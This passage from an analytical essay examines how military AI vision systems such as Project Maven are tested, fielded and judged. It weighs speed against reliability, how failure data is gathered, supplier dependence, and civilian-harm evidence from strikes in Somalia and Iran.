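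In November 2025 he put the argument in general terms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something that fails or wastes money. Operational risk is the chance that troops die or lose a battle, for example because a useful weapon arrived too late. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 likewise treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfect systems. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under the chief technology officer had let it deliver faster.

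The old system was not very efficient. Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapons buying, said in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) that problems in this area, including in testing, had persisted through many administrations over 35 years.

Delaying a system for more testing can also lose an army many hits. Suppose a guidance module raises a drone's hit rate from 20% to 60%, and an army launches 1,000 drones a month. Each extra month of testing then means 400 fewer hits. Even if the module only raised the rate to 40%, a month's delay would mean 200 fewer. As long as a miss only wastes a drone, it would be a mistake to hold the module back just to measure its hit rate more precisely.

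DOT&E supports much of this programme. In its annual report it promised to use data from every stage of a system's life, including contractors' tests and the first versions that troops use, and to help build diagnostics into software to reveal faults sooner. GAO's advice overlaps with this. Its 13 recommendations included involving testers in acquisition strategies, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' views throughout. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether someone independent should count the failures, and how many people that requires.

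On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare and try out a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command could learn quickly because the people who fly the drones would also test them, but it would have a strong interest in passing the drones it had asked for.

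### When early use produces failure data

The best technical argument for fielding a vision model early is that real use can supply the examples of failure that its developers need. Developers receive about N × p × q examples, where N is the number of uses, p is the failure rate and q is the share of failures that somebody notices and records.

Suppose a video detector reports 100,000 objects a month and 10% of the reports are wrong. If analysts reject and record nine in ten of the errors, the developers get 9,000 labelled false alarms a month. If an air-defence system identifies 200 aircraft a month, gets 1% of them wrong and has half of its errors noticed, its developers get one example a month. Developers also learn less from early use as a model improves, because it fails less often.

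The share that somebody notices differs greatly between tasks:

| Use | How people learn of an error | Cost of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting drone video | An analyst rejects a false alarm, but few people see the misses | Usually a few seconds |
| Attack drone filmed by a second drone | The second drone's video shows what it hit | A drone, and possibly a bystander |
| Air defence | An attacker gets through, or a friendly aircraft doesn't return | Lives |
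| Landing by camera | A monitor catches the error, or the aircraft crashes | A repeated approach, or lives |
| Planned strikes on buildings | Investigators or journalists visit the site | Lives |

Maven's early use in Somalia fits the first row. On a test range, the team would have struggled to learn as quickly how much the flickering boxes annoyed people during an operation.

Patriot is a counterexample to the argument for fielding systems early to learn from their failures. It fired at friendly aircraft so rarely that earlier fielding would have given the Army few failures to learn from, and the two in 2003 were fatal. The Army could have learned more safely from its training exercises, which had already exposed the weak radio identification.

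Silent running often gives developers data on failures without the danger. The system processes live sensor data and records what it would have done, but takes no action. An air-defence battery could do this beside a busy airport for months, and developers could learn from every airliner it labelled a missile. The method works less well for an attack drone, because its view depends on where it steers.

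Defence organisations also learn from early use only if somebody collects and studies the results. After Hegseth's order, a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. An organisation that intends to learn from use instead of long tests needs more people to analyse results from the field, so cutting testers undermines the strategy the cuts were meant to support.

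### Keeping the data and the model

A failure report is of little use if nobody can change the model. When Apple bought the Seattle start-up Xnor.ai in 2020, Project Maven lost algorithms the company had supplied. A civilian customer, the home camera company Wyze, had to remove person detection from its cameras because its contract let Xnor.ai end the arrangement at any time without giving a reason.

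A buyer's options after losing a supplier depend on which parts of the system the buyer holds. If it only has access to a service, it loses the detector the same day. If it has the weights and the right to use them, it can keep running the model but will struggle to repair it. To hire another company to continue the work, it also needs the training images, their labels, the training code and the private test sets. The images and labels are the most valuable of these for a military buyer, because a new supplier can start from a better public model but can't film past battles again.

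The June 2026 memorandum addresses part of this problem by requiring defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This also protects earlier test results from being invalidated by unannounced updates. The memorandum also orders agencies to start sharing data and models for missions they have in common, which could help with rare targets.

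The order followed a dispute over a different kind of model. In early 2026 the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government's concern about dependence is understandable, but a rule against suppliers disabling a model can delay the withdrawal of a faulty one. If a supplier discovers on a Friday night that its newest detector misses vehicles in fog, it must get approval before switching the detector off, so the government needs an official who can be reached that night and who understands the problem well enough to decide.

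### From a failed attack to a new version

That official also needs reports from the units. A useful report includes the images, the model's version, the confidence threshold, the weather and distance, and the evidence for what the object really was. Units must also report how often they used the system, because missing 30 vehicles in snow is a very poor result out of 100 but a very good one out of 30,000.

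People report fewer mistakes when they expect punishment. Since 1976, civil aviation has tried to address this through a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA, which cannot penalise anyone. Pilots who report promptly also get some protection from the regulator's penalties. If an army reprimands an operator for a system's error, as the Patriot board recommended, other operators have a reason not to report errors.

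The reports also have to reach somebody with the authority to act, which the analyst's note about changes at Minab did not. A central team can see patterns that individual units can't. If ten units each see one drone turn away from a tank at the last moment, each unit may blame bad luck, while a team with all ten videos may notice that every tank was beside a burning vehicle.

The operator of a central platform such as Maven Smart System can withdraw a model quickly by returning every user to the previous version, provided that someone has kept it. Withdrawing a model from thousands of munitions in crates near the front is much harder, because somebody may have to update each one by hand. An army should decide before such munitions are delivered who can order a recall and what evidence would justify it.

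Developers need to update detectors quickly because the enemy keeps changing. Suppose the enemy adopts new camouflage every 30 days, and a detector misses 30% of vehicles until it is retrained and 2% afterwards. The average miss rate over the 30 days is about 21% if retraining takes 20 days, and about 5% if it takes three. Three days is too short to run enough new trials to demonstrate even 99% reliability, so the developers have to rely on recorded tests and send the new version to a few units first.

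Ukraine probably comes closer to this cycle than any other country. The OCHI system gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Units also earn points for strikes they confirm on video and can spend the points on new drones through an online market. This gives crews a reason to upload their footage and lets manufacturers learn within weeks which drones units prefer.

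Crews earn points for hits, however, while developers most need footage of misses to repair a guidance module. A drone that follows the wrong object into a field earns its crew nothing, so the crew is less likely to send the video with a useful description. Ukraine could correct this by also giving a few points for footage of failed attacks. According to one Ukrainian manufacturer, fast feedback had still not made terminal guidance dependable by mid-2025.

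Other countries can copy only some of this. Ukraine has so much failure data because its crews fly many missions every day against an enemy trying to stop them, and because a poor drone is often better than none. An army at peace would have to collect failure data from exercises and silent running, with testers who have time to look for failures.

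## How reliable is reliable enough?

Testers can count a system's failures, but somebody still has to decide whether the count is low enough. In debates about military vision systems, people apply at least four standards, and a system can meet one while failing another.

The simplest standard is that software must be at least as good as the person it replaces, which is the rule on the British discussion card about measuring reliability. One member of the Maven team expects software to meet it easily. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he told Manson, according to Kraus.

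Another approach compares the whole process, including people, sensors, records and approvals, before and after the software is introduced. Maven's developers lean towards this approach when they argue that algorithms search territory nobody would otherwise examine. Critics also use it when they ask whether fewer civilians died once the military had AI.

Civil aviation sets fixed limits on failure rates. Regulators derived the strictest one from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or about one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. Even this fixed limit was therefore based on requiring new aircraft to be no worse than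 existing ones.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, but it sets no numerical threshold for reliability. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Many states take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A model's average accuracy is a poor defence under this rule. If a model is right 99% of the time overall but 70% of the time in snow, a commander who attacks in snow has to consider the 70% figure and whether there was time for another look. The duty applies whichever other standard a force adopts, but a buyer can't test a detector against it, because it concerns what people do in a particular attack.

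### The missing human baseline

Maven's team could not properly apply the simplest standard, comparison with human performance, because it had no human baseline, Manson told The Wire China. It is also unclear what the baseline should be, since a rested analyst with ten minutes and a colleague to consult will do better than a tired one with four seconds.

Even with a good baseline, equal averages can hide an important change, because people and models fail on different cases. Maven's software once found a man in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but it could not tell an intact tank from one without a turret. Suppose that analysts and a model each examine the same 1,000 vehicles:

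| Vehicles | Number | Analysts' errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military, in plain view | 800 | 4 | 0 |
| Military, half hidden by trees | 100 | 14 | 4 |
| Civilian, of an unfamiliar type | 100 | 2 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The model and the analysts are both right 98% of the time. But if the model replaced the analysts, errors about unfamiliar civilian vehicles would become eight times as common, and the people in those vehicles would suffer the consequences.

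A fair comparison between people and the model is practical. Suppose that each is wrong on about 1% of images, and testers want to measure the difference in error rates to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. They need about D × (1.96/0.005)² images, where D is the share of images on which exactly one of the two is wrong. That is about 1,500 images if the model is also wrong on half of the images people get wrong, and about 3,100 if the two are never wrong on the same image. The testers would also need to know what each image really shows, and have enough images of each kind of vehicle to fill in a table like the one above.

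### More targets, more errors

A standard based on the error rate does not account for how often a force uses the system. According to GZERO Media, Manson reports that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures are reported capacities, not counts of strikes, and the precision in the next table is hypothetical.

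| Precision | Wrong nominations in 1,000 a day | Wrong nominations in 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 50 |
| 99.8% | 2 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5 |

At 99% precision, a fivefold increase in volume raises the number of wrong nominations from 10 a day to 50. Precision has to reach 99.8% to bring that back down to 10. In general, if the volume grows by a factor of k, the error rate has to fall by the same factor, which takes log₁₀ k extra nines, or about 0.7 for a fivefold increase. Language models that speed up the handling of reports don't provide this improvement, because they don't make the bounding boxes more accurate.

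Actual use has been below these capacities. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. If 1% of the 13,500 strikes had hit the wrong place, 135 strikes would have done so. This isn't an estimate of Maven's vision errors, since "supported" covers any use of the platform and some targets came from lists that people had compiled over decades.

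People also spend less time on each target. In an interview clip carried by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, he said, one person planned about 2,000 in two weeks. Even working 12 hours a day without a break, that person would have had about five minutes per target, compared with nine to 18 days of one person's time in 2003. Sankar was promoting his product and the figures are rough, but a comparison of the two processes has to include what the 2003 planners might have noticed in the extra time.

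Fewer civilians may die even though the software makes more mistakes, if a thousand extra precise strikes replace unguided shelling or end a war sooner. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the extra strikes did replace something worse.

### Barisha and Somalia

The clearest account of civilian deaths after a Maven detection comes from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book for the software's role. While most surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm labourer named Barakat. He said the three were driving home from work at an olive press.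 The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

By the usual measures of computer vision, this detection was a success, because the software reported a vehicle and there was one. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to judge the vehicle hostile, and nobody would have had to make that judgement without the detection. Higher recall can therefore lead to more mistaken attacks if people are no better at deciding what the extra objects are.

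One strike can't show whether AI increases harm overall. Shabibi's article, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, also compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's introduction there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
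|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is weak evidence that the underlying rate rose. With so few strikes, a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the rate had stayed the same.

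A change in policy is more likely than Maven to have caused the extra strikes. In March 2017 President Trump allowed the military to attack al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, within a defined "area of active hostilities" in Somalia. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and loosened a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Strikes rose before the software arrived. By November 2017 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had tracked nearly 30 that year, according to Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017). It is less clear how much the near-certainty rule changed in practice, because the general in charge of US operations in Africa said in April 2017 that he would keep it, according to Informed Comment (2018).

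Later years also suggest that presidents affect the number of strikes more than software does. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden even though Maven was spreading through the US military.

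The death counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for inclusion help to expose covert American strikes but can also lead to other forces' strikes being counted as American. The two periods total at least 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The new analysis presumably includes strikes with weaker attribution, unless Airwars has revised its records. Official figures are much lower. In early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of operations over more than a decade, although its own documents listed seven reports of harm in the first half of 2019 alone, according to The Intercept (2020).

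The public also doesn't know which strikes used Maven. Operators in Somalia disconnected the first version, so some of the 153 strikes were probably carried out without it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Maven led to more civilian deaths. It supports Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, though a modest reduction would not have shown up in these numbers.

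### Would an algorithm have held fire?

Some Maven staff are confident that their software would have prevented past mistakes, including the Kabul drone strike of 2021. Kraus reports that a team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson, "An algorithm would never have taken that shot." A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven objected that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how".

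Before the Kabul strike, the people watching the video followed a white car for about eight hours and wrongly concluded that it belonged to an Islamic State plot. A program that correctly labelled it "car" would not have helped. But an Air Force review found that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch, and software that detects people might have flagged the child in time. The same software could do little for a family asleep indoors. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation that counted at least 3,336 civilians killed or wounded between 2007 and May 2025, with an especially heavy toll at night, when relatives may be at home with the target.

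Researchers could test the claim about past attacks by running a model on the original recordings. They would have to include many correct attacks along with the mistaken ones, because a model that flagged every attack as a mistake would catch all the real mistakes. If a model flagged nine out of ten mistaken attacks but also half of the correct ones, commanders would soon ignore it.

The evaluation start-up Vals showed general-purpose AI models public satellite images of the school that American missiles hit in Minab, and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that such systems are "not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. The results are limited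 evidence against Albergotti's view that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because Vals simplified the task and a program built to compare old and new images might do much better. Without analysts' results on the same images, we also can't tell whether the model is worse than a person.

The best evidence would come from new strikes. The military could record whether a model contributed to each one, introduce the software to different units in random order under the same rules of engagement, and have independent investigators count the civilian harm. If the software cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven to one in ten, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 217 strikes in Somalia over four years were too few to detect it reliably. The war with Iran had enough strikes,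 but almost all of them used Maven, so there are few strikes without it for comparison.

Even basic records of whether AI was used in a strike may be missing. In February 2024 an American strike in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim killed a 20-year-old student, on a night of 85 strikes. A US official said Maven had helped choose targets, but the military later said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in that strike, according to *Проект Maven*, an article on the Latvian news site Press.lv.

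### Video archives, targets and landings

A detector that misses half of the vehicles is still useful for archived drone video that nobody would otherwise watch, so demanding 99.9% reliability would be a mistake. The detector becomes dangerous if somebody later treats the absence of detections as proof that an area was empty.

The same detector could be useful or dangerous on an attack drone, depending on what it is used to decide. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. That is tolerable if a pilot finds the others, since a high miss rate mostly means lost opportunities for the user. Attacking a wrong target can kill the wrong person, so buyers should set a separate and much stricter limit for wrong attacks than for misses. The legal duty to verify the target remains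 even when the software is better than an average soldier.

A camera-based landing system replaces pilots and instruments that already work very well, so it has a high standard to match. If 100 aircraft each land twice a day, the fleet makes 73,000 landings a year, and at 99.99% reliability about seven of them would fail. No air force would accept that for aircraft with crews and passengers. A fixed limit on the failure rate makes sense here because flights are numerous and similar enough to count. For cheap reconnaissance drones, seven losses a year might be far fewer than the enemy causes.

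### Delay and repeated errors

If a model would save lives, delaying it for another year of testing means more people die. The Maven team member made this argument about Kabul, and it is the humanitarian version of the Pentagon's case for speed. Before Maven, strikes in Somalia killed at least one civilian a month on average. If software would have prevented 30% of those deaths, each year of delay would have meant about four more deaths.

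That calculation assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. If the software also led commanders to strike 2.4 times as often, which was the increase in Somalia, the two-year toll would rise from 25 to about 42 even with a 30% cut in deaths per strike. Deaths per strike would have to fall by 58% to keep the total level. The argument for speed also depends on the strength of the evidence that the model helps. If the model would increase deaths by 30%, a year's delay would save the same four lives. A delay is most useful when testers use it to find out whether the model would reduce or increase deaths, for example by running it silently alongside the existing process.

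The main reply to the argument for speed is that a shared model repeats the same error everywhere. Suppose that forces will meet one type of ambulance 1,000 times. If each analyst independently has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a military lorry, there will be about ten mistakes, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If they all rely on a single model that has a 1% chance of a blind spot that makes it misidentify this ambulance every time, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. Two systems with the same average reliability can therefore carry very different risks of disaster. Every US combatant command uses Maven Smart System, but it draws on many models, so it is unknown how widely any one blind spot would be shared.

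Human analysts also share errors, because they learn from the same manuals and rely on the same databases. An outdated entry can mislead all of them. Developers can repair a shared model once for everyone, while correcting the habits of a thousand analysts takes much longer.

The harm from a shared blind spot depends on how quickly somebody notices it and withdraws the model. At ten encounters with the ambulance a day, a force that withdraws the model after five days will have made 50 mistakes, and one that takes a month will have made 300. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that no Pentagon rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would limit the repeated mistakes, but the work would return to a process whose own error rate nobody has published.
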